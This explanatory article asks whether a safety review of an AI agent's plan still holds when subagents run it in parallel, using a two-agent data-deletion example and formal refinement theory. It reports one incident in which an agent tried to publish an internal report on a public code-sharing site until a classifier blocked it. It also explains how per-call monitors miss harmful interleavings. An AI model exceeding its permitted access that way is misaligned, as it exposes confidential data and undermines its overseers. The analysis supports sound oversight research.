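# Whether a safety check on an AI agent's plan still holds when the plan is carried out in parallel

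## The question and a worked example

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out by calling software tools. Many agents first write a plan, which a person or another program can check for safety before anything runs. Carrying out the plan means breaking its steps into smaller operations, and current systems often give those operations to several tools or other agents at the same time. The plan does not specify the exact order of the operations, and some orders can cause harm that a reader would not find in any of the plan's steps. The question is when a safety check on the plan still holds for the run. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this question since the 1970s because it also arises in operating systems and databases.

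### From a plan to calls that run at the same time

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. If a user wants to file the receipts from a business trip, the agent might plan to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, and submit it. It would then work through those steps in sequence.

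Every contact with the outside world in such a loop is a tool call, a request that the surrounding software run some function with given arguments. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) represent a call as a function that takes a tool, its arguments and the current state of the environment, and returns feedback to the model and a new state. Under this definition, each call starts from the state the previous call left, so nothing changes the state between calls. In practice, agents have moved away from this strict sequence. The same survey lists race conditions, faults that depend on which of two activities happens first, among the core bottlenecks for agents that change shared state in parallel.

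An agent's plan can easily end up running in parallel. A model can request several tool calls in a single response, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* allows the developer's code to run them one after another or all at once. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) defines one action of its agent as a set of parallel calls, each to either an ordinary tool or a subagent. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent has its own tools, permissions and context window (the text the model can take into account). According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents start in the background by default, so several can run while the main conversation continues. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also starts specialised agents in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

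*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which early subagents had the same tools as the main agent, and conflicts arose when both tried to update the to-do list at the same time. The developers took the task-list tools away from the subagents. On a much larger scale, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, ran one lead agent and 999 helpers for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own isolated machine, but all of them claimed tasks and logged finished work in one shared database.

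### Why an overseer might check only the plan

Nobody can review every call that a thousand agents make, and people do this badly even with one agent. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code partly because users tune out repeated requests for permission. In this mode, the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent changes anything. Users seem to read plans more carefully than they read requests to permit a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39% of plans and only 3% of those requests. That gap is weak evidence about safety, since a user may reject a plan for taking the wrong approach, and most single actions are probably harmless.

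The same publication reports a more telling controlled study, in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so these rates may understate how often people would refuse in real work, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

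Approving the plan can also be the last decision a person makes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a user who approves a plan can let the session continue in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. More detailed plans made under the approved one may get no review at all. In an experimental Claude Code feature, a lead agent divides work among teammates, and a teammate can write a plan for its own share. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* states that the software approves such a plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, although the teammate's edits and commands still go through permission checks.

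The auto-mode classifier is an example of a monitor, a component that watches proposed or completed actions and can block or report them. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Martin and colleagues used two monitors, a classifier that checked every shell command and file edit before it ran and another that reviewed the agents' actions offline. An overseer can therefore check the agents' actions as well as the plan. But a monitor that judges calls one at a time can miss a failure in a parallel run, because the run can go wrong even when no single call is bad. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the general worry that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes overall. A few definitions make this worry precise for the narrower case of a plan carried out in parallel.

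### Definitions

A *plan* describes steps to take, each treated as a single action. *Refinement* replaces an abstract step, or a whole abstract program, with a more detailed one that should behave only in ways the abstract one allows. For example, "Archive the logs" might become four operations: compress the folder, upload the archive, compare the two versions, and delete the folder.

One run of a system produces a *trace*, the sequence of its states or actions. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite part of one trace. For example, if a run deletes the last copy of a file, the trace up to that deletion is enough to show the violation. "The clean-up eventually finishes" is not a safety property, because no finite part of a trace can refute it. An *invariant* is a condition that must be true in every reachable state, meaning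 every state that some run can produce.

An *atomic step* is one that no other activity can interrupt or observe half done. An *interleaving* is one order in which the steps of parallel activities can take place. Each activity's steps stay in sequence, but steps of other activities may fall between them.

### Two agents, two copies

Suppose a company keeps two copies of a dataset in storage that two clean-up agents can both reach. Agent A is assigned to remove copy 1, and agent B is assigned to remove copy 2. The invariant is that at least one copy must remain, so the plan gives each agent a single step: delete the assigned copy if the other copy exists.

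If each step is atomic, there are two possible orders. When A goes first, it finds copy 2 and deletes copy 1; B then finds no copy 1 and leaves copy 2 alone. When B goes first, copy 1 survives. A reviewer can show that both orders are safe without listing them, because a step deletes a copy only when the other copy exists, and it leaves that other copy in place. No step can therefore delete the last copy, however often the agents repeat their steps.

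An agent with ordinary file tools would probably make two calls, one to check and one to delete. A1 is agent A's check for copy 2, and A2 is its deletion of copy 1, which goes ahead only if A1 found copy 2. B1 and B2 are the matching calls for agent B. If each agent makes its two calls in order, the four calls can interleave in six ways.

| Order of the calls | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
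| A1, A2, B1, B2 | A deletes copy 1; B finds it missing and deletes nothing | Copy 2 |
| B1, B2, A1, A2 | B deletes copy 2; A finds it missing and deletes nothing | Copy 1 |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | Both checks succeed; A deletes, then B | Nothing |
| A1, B1, B2, A2 | Both checks succeed; B deletes, then A | Nothing |
| B1, A1, A2, B2 | Both checks succeed; A deletes, then B | Nothing |
| B1, A1, B2, A2 | Both checks succeed; B deletes, then A | Nothing |

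The two safe orders are the serial ones, in which one agent finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both agents check before either deletes, and the company loses its data.

In all six cases, each agent follows its own rule and every check is correct when it runs. In the four bad orders, the agent that deletes last acts on a *stale premise*, a fact that was true when the agent checked it but is no longer true when the agent acts on it. The way language-model agents are built makes them prone to this. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value an agent has read stays unchanged in its context. The agent keeps reasoning from that value until something prompts it to check again.

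The two agents also never write to the same object. A deletes only copy 1 and B deletes only copy 2, so the conflict is between what one agent reads and what the other writes. Database engineers call this pattern write skew. The usual advice for parallel agents, to keep their writes apart, does not prevent it. Anthropic tells users of agent teams to give each teammate a different set of files, and the clean-up agents already comply. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also describes the option of giving each session a separate checkout of the code repository, but that does not isolate a storage service that both agents can reach. The pattern also occurs in practice, as Lyu and colleagues measured a real anomaly between two agents with separate writes on a live computing cluster.

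Replacing the single step with a check and a deletion is a correct refinement for an agent working alone, because the two calls always give the same result as the atomic step. When the second agent runs alongside it, the same two calls can empty the storage, which the abstract steps never do. Whether the detailed version refines the abstract one therefore depends on what else is running, so a reviewer cannot tell from the step alone.

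Four of the six possible orders are bad, but the six need not be equally likely. If each agent deleted within a millisecond of checking, and the agents started at unrelated times, the bad orders would be rare. But a language model usually has to generate the deletion call after the check, which lengthens the gap. Lyu and colleagues say that an agent's transaction, the whole group of reads and writes that belong together, lasts seconds to minutes, orders of magnitude longer than a typical database transaction. If a lead agent starts both clean-up agents in the same response, both checks may well happen before either deletion.

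Checking each call doesn't help if the monitor reads only the text of the proposed calls. Each deletion follows a successful check, so the monitor has no basis for blocking either one. A monitor that inspects the storage immediately before each deletion would stop the second one, provided that nothing can change between the inspection and the deletion. Otherwise, it has the same gap as the agents. Anthropic has built a check of this sort for one kind of case. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the auto-mode classifier receives the current status of the code repository. Inspecting the final result would always reveal the loss, but only after the data is gone.

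### The number of orders

With six interleavings, a reviewer can simply read the list. The list grows quickly. Two agents with *n* steps each produce a run of 2*n* steps in total. Since each agent's own sequence is fixed, choosing which *n* of the 2*n* positions belong to the first agent determines the whole order. The number of interleavings is therefore

(2*n*)! / (*n*!)²

For *n* = 2 this gives 24 / 4 = 6, as in the table. It gives 20 for *n* = 3, 252 for *n* = 5, and 184,756 for *n* = 10. A reviewer who spent one second on each order would need more than two days for two agents with ten steps each. Each further step per agent multiplies the count by nearly four. Adding agents also increases the count, and three agents with ten steps each have more than five trillion interleavings.

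Many of these orders produce the same result. If two steps touch unrelated files, swapping them changes nothing, and automated verification tools use this to skip large numbers of equivalent orders. But these tools must be given each step's reads and writes in advance. That is often impossible for agents because they work out their plans as they go, a point Lyu and colleagues make about writes. Reads are also hard to predict, since an agent may search a whole repository before it changes one line. An overseer who wants assurance about all orders therefore needs an argument that covers them without checking each one, like the argument for the atomic steps.

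### Three ways a plan-level check can fail

**The abstract step was not atomic.** The reviewer judged "delete your copy if the other exists" as one action, but the system performed two, a check and then a deletion. The plan included everyone involved and was safe as written. The error was to assume that nothing could happen between the two actions. Making the step atomic, for example by letting only one agent use the storage at a time, fixes the fault. An outdated check by an automated component contributed to the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025.

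**Another party changed the state.** The invariant can fail even without agent B if the storage service has an expiry rule that deletes old files. Agent A finds copy 2 and deletes copy 1 in one atomic step, exactly as planned, and an hour later the expiry rule removes copy 2. Atomicity does not prevent this, because the plan did not include the expiry rule and the rule does not check the invariant. A change made by one activity that falsifies something another activity relies on is called *interference*. The reviewer would have needed an assumption about everything else with access to the storage, and a way to enforce it.

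**The executor did not follow the plan.** An agent might skip the check, misread the result or delete both copies. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the auto-mode classifier blocked it. This category also includes deliberate replanning. The search agent in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) plans subtasks for parallel execution before it runs any tool, then revises the plan at intervals based on what it finds. If an overseer approved only the original plan, the approval does not cover the revised steps.

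A single accident can combine these causes, but they need different remedies. Better training and closer monitoring of individual agents mainly address departures from the plan. They help much less with steps that were not atomic or with changes by other parties, which can cause harm even when every agent follows the plan exactly. The following sections focus on those two causes.

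## Proofs that refinement preserves safety, and the properties it does not preserve

Programmers often prove something about a short, abstract description of a program and then write a longer version that a machine can run. A proof of a safety property also covers the longer version under one condition, which the split version of the clean-up plan breaks. A longer version that meets the condition can still lose other properties, such as keeping a secret.

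### The refinement calculus

The refinement calculus is a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in small steps, each of which preserves the guarantees of the previous version. Ralph-Johan Back began developing it in the late 1970s, and Carroll Morgan's group at Oxford developed another version in the 1980s. Both built on Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest precondition*. For a program *P* and a condition *R*, the weakest precondition wp(*P*, *R*) describes exactly the starting states from which *P* is certain to finish with *R* true. For example, if *P* adds 1 to a whole number *x* and *R* is "*x* is greater than 5", then wp(*P*, *R*) is "*x* is greater than 4".

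Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, use this idea to put programs in order. A program *Q* refines *P*, written *P* ⊑ *Q*, if for every condition *R*

wp(*P*, *R*) implies wp(*Q*, *R*).

*Q* is certain to achieve whatever *P* is certain to achieve from the same start. So if a starting condition ensures that *P* achieves *R*, it implies wp(*P*, *R*), which implies wp(*Q*, *R*), and it therefore ensures that *Q* achieves *R* too.

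In one of their examples, *P* may halve *x* if *x* is even and may divide it by three if it is a multiple of three. From 6, *P* can produce either 3 or 2. From 7, neither option applies and *P* guarantees nothing. The refinement *Q* halves even numbers and divides all others by three, dropping any remainder. From 6 it always produces 3, and from 7 it finishes with 2. *Q* behaves differently from *P* but is an acceptable substitute because every guarantee that holds for *P* also holds for *Q*.

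Morgan and colleagues also prove that if *P* ⊑ *Q*, then replacing *P* with *Q* inside a larger program refines the larger program. A developer can therefore refine one part of a program and leave the rest alone. The same theorem for plans would let an overseer avoid rechecking the whole plan each time an agent worked out one step in detail. But the proof covers only three ways of building larger programs from smaller ones: running the parts in sequence, choosing between them, and looping. It does not cover running them in parallel. Back and von Wright's textbook *Refinement Calculus* (1997) also leaves parallel systems for a separate book.

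The clean-up plan shows why the missing case matters. Let *c1* and *c2* be true as long as copy 1 and copy 2 exist, so that the invariant is "*c1* or *c2*". Agent A's atomic step is

if *c2* then *c1* := false

where ":=" gives the variable on the left the value on the right. The step never deletes the last copy and cannot restore a lost one, so the weakest precondition for ending with the invariant true is the invariant itself.

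The split version stores the result of the check in a variable *m*, for memory, and acts on it later:

*m* := *c2*; if *m* then *c1* := false

Working backward from the deletion gives the weakest precondition of the split step. The deletion preserves the invariant if, just before it, *c2* is true whenever *m* is true, and the invariant holds whenever *m* is false. Right after the check, the first part always holds because the check has just copied *c2* into *m*, and the second part reduces to the invariant itself. The same calculation works for any condition that does not mention *m*, so splitting the step is a correct refinement by the rules of the calculus.

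The calculation assumes that *c2* does not change between the check and the deletion. Agent B can break that assumption in the parallel run, so proofs about parallel programs have to deal with such interference explicitly.

### Why trace inclusion preserves safety

Weakest preconditions describe only where a program starts and ends, which is not enough for a system whose parts interact as it runs. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) therefore compares whole traces. It defines one system as implementing another if the second allows every externally visible behaviour of the first. Here, each trace covers the entire system, including every agent, so each interleaving of the agents' calls contributes its own trace.

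The two descriptions may represent the same thing differently, so comparing them requires a translation, *f*. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a register's starting value is −3 in one description and a string of bits in the other, and checking whether these agree requires a rule for reading bits as numbers. For the clean-up plan, a suitable translation keeps whether each copy exists and drops each agent's memory.

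Suppose that *f* turns every finite opening part of a concrete trace into the opening part of some trace that the abstract system allows. Let *S* be a safety property that every abstract trace satisfies. Then every concrete trace, translated by *f*, satisfies *S* as well:

1. Suppose some concrete trace violates *S*.
2. Since *S* is a safety property, the violation shows up in a finite opening part of that trace, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
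3. By assumption, *f* turns this part into the opening part of an allowed abstract trace.
4. That abstract trace therefore violates *S*, which contradicts the choice of *S*.

The argument does not depend on how many agents there are or in what order they run, so it applies to parallel systems as well as sequential ones, and to rare orders as well as common ones. It does depend on the assumption about every concrete trace. Anything that can change the storage has to appear in those traces, including an expiry rule that the plan's author forgot. The translation *f* also has to preserve the property. It preserves "at least one copy remains", but it would not preserve a rule about what the agents remember, because *f* discards that information.

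### Refinement mappings and simulation

Checking the assumption trace by trace is hopeless, given how fast the number of interleavings grows. Abadi and Lamport reduce it to a check on single steps. A *refinement mapping* is a function from concrete states to abstract states that meets these conditions:

- It leaves the externally visible part of the state unchanged.
- It takes every concrete starting state to an abstract starting state.
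- It turns every concrete step into a step that the abstract system allows, or into no change at all.

A fourth condition concerns liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, so safety proofs can omit it. The other three give trace inclusion by induction, since the translated trace starts correctly and each further step keeps it within what the abstract system allows. For two agents with ten steps each, the proof has to cover only twenty steps, however many interleavings there are. Most of the effort goes into showing that each step has a match in the abstract system from every state in which it could occur.

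Without the first condition, a mapping could translate "both copies gone" as "both copies present", and any clean-up would pass.

A step may leave the abstract state unchanged because a detailed system does many things that its abstract description leaves out. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, use a clock as an example. A specification of a clock that shows only the hour should also accept a clock that shows minutes as well. Between two changes of the hour, the second clock takes 59 steps that change only the minutes. These are *stuttering steps*, which change nothing at the abstract level. An agent's check is also a stuttering step, since it changes what the agent knows but not the storage.

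A mapping also determines when an abstract step counts as done. Lamport and Merz give the example of a system that receives numbers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The abstract version keeps a count and a running total, while the detailed version keeps the whole list. The obvious mapping takes the length of the list as the count and its sum as the total. But the detailed version adds a number to its list as soon as the number arrives, while the abstract version updates its total only when it outputs the new average. Between those two moments, the mapping has to ignore the last number on the list. Similarly, anyone writing a proof about a step such as "archive the logs" would have to decide whether the step counts as done when the upload has finished but the deletion has not.

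A detailed system can be correct even when no refinement mapping exists from its states to those of the abstract system. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten freely chosen values in sequence. The abstract system chooses all ten before displaying any, while the detailed one chooses each value as it displays it. An observer could not tell them apart, but after the first display, the detailed system's state does not contain the nine remaining values that the mapping would have to supply. Adding a *prophecy variable* solves this problem. It is an extra part of the state that predicts later choices without affecting what the system does. In a later note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport credits Jim Saxe with the example that showed that recording the past was not enough.

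Abadi and Lamport prove that, under certain technical conditions, a mapping can always be found for a correct implementation by adding variables that record the past and "prophecy variables" that predict the future. But Lamport and Merz say they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind. Failing to find a mapping is therefore only weak evidence that a plan is unsafe, whereas a trace that reaches a forbidden state proves it.

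Many proofs use *forward simulation*, which replaces the function with a relation, so that one concrete state can correspond to several abstract ones. Whenever two states correspond and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system must be able to take zero or more steps that look the same from outside and lead to a state that corresponds to the new concrete state. The same induction shows that forward simulation also implies trace inclusion.

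### Where the clean-up plan fails the test

For agent A working alone, the mapping that drops the agents' memories works. The check is a stuttering step, and the deletion matches A's atomic step because copy 2 still exists when it happens. With both agents running, one of the bad orders goes like this:

| Call | What remains afterwards | Matching step in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (A checks) | Both copies | No change |
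| B1 (B checks) | Both copies | No change |
| A2 (A deletes copy 1) | Copy 2 | A's atomic step |
| B2 (B deletes copy 2) | Nothing | None |

The first three calls pass. The last one fails because it takes the storage from "copy 2 only" to "nothing", which no step in the plan does. In the "copy 2 only" state, A's atomic step tries to delete copy 1, which is already gone, and B's atomic step leaves copy 2 in place because copy 1 is missing.

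The split version is not a refinement of the two-agent plan, and no other mapping would make it one. The first condition requires every mapping to leave the contents of storage unchanged, and storage is never empty in any trace of the plan. Adding variables for the past or the future would not change that. The loss of the data doesn't contradict the theorem about safety properties, because the theorem applies only to refinements. The reviewer's proof that the atomic steps are safe is also still correct, but it doesn't apply to the calls that the agents made.

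The comparison also suggests a repair: the storage service could offer a single call that deletes copy 1 only if copy 2 exists at that moment, and a matching call for copy 2. The agents could still make their early checks, which would remain stuttering steps. Each conditional deletion would match an atomic step of the plan from every state, whatever the agent remembers, so the reviewer's proof would cover all orders of the calls. The condition has to concern the other copy. Many storage systems offer a write that succeeds only if the object being written has not changed since the caller read it, but that would not help here, because A writes to copy 1 and the danger comes from a change to copy 2.

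### Linearizability

A storage service may handle thousands of requests at once on many machines, so "at that moment" needs a definition. Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced *linearizability*, the condition that each operation on a shared object appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) defines linearizability in terms of a history, the record of all calls to the object and all its replies. A history is linearizable if its operations can be put in a single sequence that meets two requirements. An object that ran them one at a time in that order must give the same replies, and an operation that returned before another started must come before it in the sequence. Operations that overlapped in time may go in either order, and one that has not yet returned may count as done or as not yet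 begun.

Suppose the two conditional deletions overlap. A linearizable service may let A's succeed and refuse B's, or the reverse. If both calls report success, the service is not linearizable, because in any sequential order the second deletion should have found the other copy missing and been refused. The overseer's proof would not hold for such a service.

Linearizability is useful because of a theorem about every program that uses the object. One object *observationally refines* another if a program using the first can do only what it could also do using the second. Attiya and Enea report that Filipović and colleagues proved linearizability equivalent to observational refinement when the abstract object is atomic, meaning that it behaves as if a single lock let in one operation at a time. So a safety property proved for a program on the assumption that its calls are atomic still holds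 when the program runs with a linearizable object. This is trace inclusion again, with the program's own actions as the visible part.

The theorem also assumes that the program and the object interact only through calls and replies. An agent with a shell can break that assumption if it can reach the service's underlying files directly.

The guarantee covers each of the object's operations individually. If the service offers "does this copy exist?" and "delete this copy" as separate operations, the clean-up agents can still lose the data even though the service is linearizable. Each of the four calls in the table takes effect at a single instant, as linearizability requires. A guarantee for a group of calls by one agent needs a different condition, serializability. So knowing that the database is linearizable is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which of its operations correspond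 to the steps of the plan.

### A correct refinement that reveals a secret

Suppose a specification lets a system output 0 or 1, and the system also holds a secret bit. A program that outputs the secret bit is a correct refinement by every definition so far. Any condition the specification guarantees must hold whether the output is 0 or 1, so it still holds when the output equals the secret. The specification also allows both of the program's traces, "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1".

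The implementation follows a basic principle of the calculus, that any narrowing of the choices a specification leaves to the implementer is a refinement. Back and von Wright give the example of a specification that sets *x* to some value from 0 to 9. Setting *x* to 3 refines it, and so does choosing between 3 and 7. But the implementer can narrow the choice in a way that depends on something confidential.

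Refining a plan can reveal confidential information even when it preserves every safety property. Suppose a reviewer approves "email the three applicants, in any order", and the agent sends the emails in order of a confidential ranking. The plan allowed every order, so no safety property fails, but anyone who compares the arrival times can infer the ranking.

Detecting the leak in the secret-bit system requires comparing runs with different secrets, because any single trace, such as "secret 1, output 1", could also come from a harmless system that picks its output without regard to the secret. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a set of traces taken together. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces. One example is noninterference, which requires that the actions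 of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Attiya and Enea give a statistical example, a limit on the average response time over all runs. A limit on the average within each run is a trace property.

The proof for safety properties fails here because it applies only to properties that can be checked one trace at a time. If every trace of the abstract system is acceptable, any selection from those traces is acceptable too. Secrecy in the secret-bit example requires certain traces to be possible. An outsider who sees output 1 remains uncertain about the secret only if "secret 0, output 1" could also have happened, and the refinement removed that trace.

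Refinement does preserve some requirements that compare several traces. One is that any two of the system's runs with the same public inputs have the same output. If this holds for every pair of traces in a set, it holds for every pair in a smaller set. The specification that freely allows 0 or 1 already violates this requirement before refinement. An overseer who cares about secrecy can therefore insist that the plan fix everything an outsider can observe, using only public information. In the email example, the overseer would approve "in alphabetical order" and reject "in any order". This makes the plan less flexible, and timing is hard to fix this way when calls run in parallel.

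### How scheduling can leak information

Parallel execution adds free choices about which call proceeds next. Researchers call whatever makes these choices the *scheduler*. They usually assume the worst case, in which the scheduler can base each decision on everything that has happened so far, including the results of random choices.

Linearizability does not preserve hyperproperties against such a scheduler. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Lahav and Shoham, 2024) gives the simplest example. One thread (a sequence of steps that runs alongside others) writes 1 and then 2 to a shared variable, then tosses a fair coin whose sides are 1 and 2. A second thread reads the variable once. If the read is atomic, no scheduler can make the value it returns match the coin more than half the time, because a read before the toss has already returned its value when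 the coin lands, and a read after the toss can only return 2.

Now suppose the read loads the variable twice and returns either value. This is still linearizable, since both values were current at some instant during the read. But the scheduler can place the first load after the first write and the second load after the second write, so the reader holds both 1 and 2. The scheduler can then pause the reader until the coin lands and have it return the matching value every time.

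That read operation is contrived, but Lahav and Shoham show that ABD, a well-known protocol, has the same weakness. ABD simulates shared memory across machines that may crash. A reader asks all the machines for their latest value and waits for a majority to reply. With three or more machines, a scheduler can delay the replies until after the toss, then deliver replies from a majority that makes the read return the matching value.

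Attiya and Enea's main example leaks a secret through a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first. Two threads add 0 and 1, in that order, and then each removes an item. A third thread waits for both additions, adds a 2, and reads a secret bit. If the stack is atomic, the scheduler cannot make the item that the first thread removes equal the secret in every run. The result of any removal before the secret is read is already fixed, and a later removal cannot return the 0 because the other items are above it.

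To remove an item, the published stack that Attiya and Enea examine first notes how far the stored items extend, then searches downwards from that point. While the stack holds only the 0 and the 1, the scheduler lets both removals finish the first step and pauses them. It then runs the third thread. If the secret is 1, it resumes the first thread's removal first, which takes the 1. If the secret is 0, it resumes the second thread's removal first, which leaves the 0 for the first thread. In both cases the first thread gets the secret, although an atomic stack could have produced each individual trace.

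This model is pessimistic for most agent systems, because network delays and load balancers aren't normally adversarial. It is more realistic when a lead agent reads intermediate results and decides which subagent to start or resume next. That agent controls some of the scheduling, but it rarely controls the steps inside a storage service, and both examples require pausing an operation partway through.

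### Stronger conditions that preserve hyperproperties

In both examples, the scheduler exploits the fact that the order of the pending operations is still open when the coin lands or the third thread reads the secret. *Strong linearizability*, which Golab, Higham and Woelfel proposed, removes this freedom. It requires that once operations have been assigned an order, later events may only add operations to the end of it.

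Attiya and Enea generalise the idea to abstract objects that need not be atomic. Their condition, *strong observational refinement*, requires every scheduler for the concrete object to have a counterpart for the abstract object under which any given program produces exactly the same set of traces. Ordinary refinement requires only that each concrete trace appear among the abstract ones. Because strong observational refinement makes the two sets equal, every hyperproperty (a requirement on the whole set of traces) carries over from the abstract object to the concrete one.

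The condition requires the abstract check to show that the hyperproperty holds for the abstract system under every scheduler, including one that can see the secret when it resolves the system's free choices. The specification "output 0 or 1" would fail that check, because a scheduler could resolve the choice by copying the secret. The overseer would find the leak while reviewing the specification, before anyone implemented it.

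Lahav and Shoham describe strong linearizability as rarely achievable and note that no strongly linearizable object offers guarantees similar to ABD's in the same setting. One alternative is to accept a less simple abstract description. Attiya and Enea consider an operation that reads a whole array while others are updating it, making repeated passes until two in a row agree. This operation strongly refines one that takes several instantaneous snapshots and returns any of them, but not one that takes a single instantaneous snapshot. A proof about the several-snapshot description is more work, but it accounts for the scheduler's real influence over the result. Lahav and Shoham construct similar descriptions for shared variables, including one that covers ABD.

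### Why progress needs further assumptions

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property of the clean-up plan. It also meets every condition for a refinement mapping except the fourth, because a step that changes nothing is always allowed. Lamport and Merz note that their clock specification permits a clock that stops forever. The proof for safety properties cannot rule this out, since no finite part of a trace shows that a clock will never move again.

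Proving that something eventually happens requires adding a *fairness* condition. For the clock, the condition is that the system never halts for good in a state where a real step is possible. For a set of agents, it would be something like "no subagent that is ready to act waits forever". The plan cannot guarantee this because it is an assumption about the software that runs the agents, and an outage or an exhausted budget can make it false.

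Attiya and Enea mistakenly claimed that strong observational refinement holds exactly when a forward simulation exists, which would have given a convenient step-by-step way to prove it. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which two threads try to add to a shared counter. Each reads the counter, tries to store the new value, and starts again if the store fails. In this implementation, a read by one thread makes the other thread's pending store fail, even though the counter has not changed. A scheduler can therefore alternate the threads so that neither ever finishes, although both keep getting turns.

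With an atomic counter, both additions always finish. Yet a forward simulation exists, because it can match every failed attempt with a stuttering step. Forward simulation therefore does not preserve the requirement that each call eventually returns, or guarantee strong observational refinement when infinite runs are included. Derrick and colleagues repaired the proof method by adding a sufficient condition, which is that a measure of remaining work must decrease with every stuttering step and cannot decrease forever.

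It turned out to be stricter than necessary. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, allow a stuttering step that does not reduce the measure if the abstract system could also run forever without responding at that point. This change makes the simulation condition equivalent to strong observational refinement. The earlier error arose because Attiya and Enea had considered only finite traces, which their paper did not make clear. Forward simulation and strong observational refinement coincide if an implementation can never run forever inside a call, so the original method remains sound for such systems. The proof that strong linearizability and strong observational refinement coincide when the abstract object is atomic also used the faulty equivalence, so Dongol and colleagues left that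 claim for re-examination.

The same counter passes the corrected test if the specification includes the possible delays. Dongol and colleagues describe an abstract counter in which a thread may either add to the counter or make another thread back off and try again. The endless run then matches a run of the abstract counter, and the implementation is a correct refinement. A reviewer of that specification can see that an addition might never finish. Agents that drop an edit and retry whenever a teammate touches the same file can block each other similarly, but a plan that lists only the finished edits doesn't show this.

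## Proofs about parallel steps that interfere with each other

The refinement calculus has no rule for running two programs in parallel, so separate correct proofs about agents A and B do not prove that the agents are correct when they run together. Computer scientists began to address this problem in the 1970s by also requiring that no step of one program undo something that another program's proof depends on.

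### Why two correct proofs can fail together

To prove agent A safe on its own, a reviewer can write down what must be true before and after each of its calls. As before, *c1* is true while copy 1 exists, *c2* is true while copy 2 exists, and *m* stores the result of A's check.

- Before the check, at least one copy exists.
- Between the check and the deletion, at least one copy exists, and copy 2 exists if *m* is true.
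- After the deletion, at least one copy exists.

Each line follows from the previous one and the call in between. Agent B has the same proof with the copies swapped and its own memory, *n*.

B can make the middle line false by deleting copy 2 in the gap. A's last line then no longer follows, even though A's reasoning contains no mistake.

A reviewer who has only the two results, "A starts safe and ends safe" and the same for B, cannot find this problem, because the results omit the middle lines. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) explains that Susan Owicki and David Gries therefore proposed combining the components' proofs instead of the statements they prove.

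### The Owicki-Gries test

The method that Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, introduced has two stages. First, prove each process correct as if it ran alone, and write an assertion (a condition that must be true at that point) before each atomic step and at the end. Then check every assertion in one process's proof against every atomic step of the others. If *P* is an assertion, *T* is a step of another process, and pre(*T*) is the assertion before *T* in that process's own proof, the requirement is

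{*P* and pre(*T*)} *T* {*P*}

This means that if *P* and pre(*T*) are true and *T* runs, *P* is still true afterwards. If every pair passes, the proofs are *interference-free*. In that case, if a parallel run starts with all the first assertions true and finishes, all the last assertions are true at the end.

The table applies the test to agent A's proof.

| Assertion in A's proof | After B's check | After B's deletion |
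|---|---|---|
| Start: at least one copy exists | Still true | Still true |
| Middle: at least one copy exists, and copy 2 exists if *m* is true | Still true | Can become false |
| End: at least one copy exists | Still true | Still true |

B's check changes only B's memory, so it can't falsify any assertion in A's proof. B's deletion preserves "at least one copy exists" because B's middle assertion ensures that copy 1 exists whenever B deletes copy 2. The single failure occurs when both copies exist and both agents have completed their checks. B's proof allows B to delete copy 2 in that state, which falsifies A's middle assertion. The table for B's proof is the mirror image, so two of the twelve interference checks fail in total.

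A correct program can fail the check if the proof's assertions are stronger than necessary. In an example from Owicki and Gries, *x* starts at 0, one process adds 1 in an atomic step, and another adds 2. The obvious assertion before the first process's step is "*x* is 0", which becomes false if the other process runs first. If that assertion is weakened to "*x* is 0 or 2", the first process ends with "*x* is 1 or 3". The same adjustment lets the second process end with "*x* is 2 or 3". The other process's step leaves each of these assertions true, and the two final ones together imply that *x* is 3. No such adjustment can prove that the clean-up agents preserve the data, because some runs lose it.

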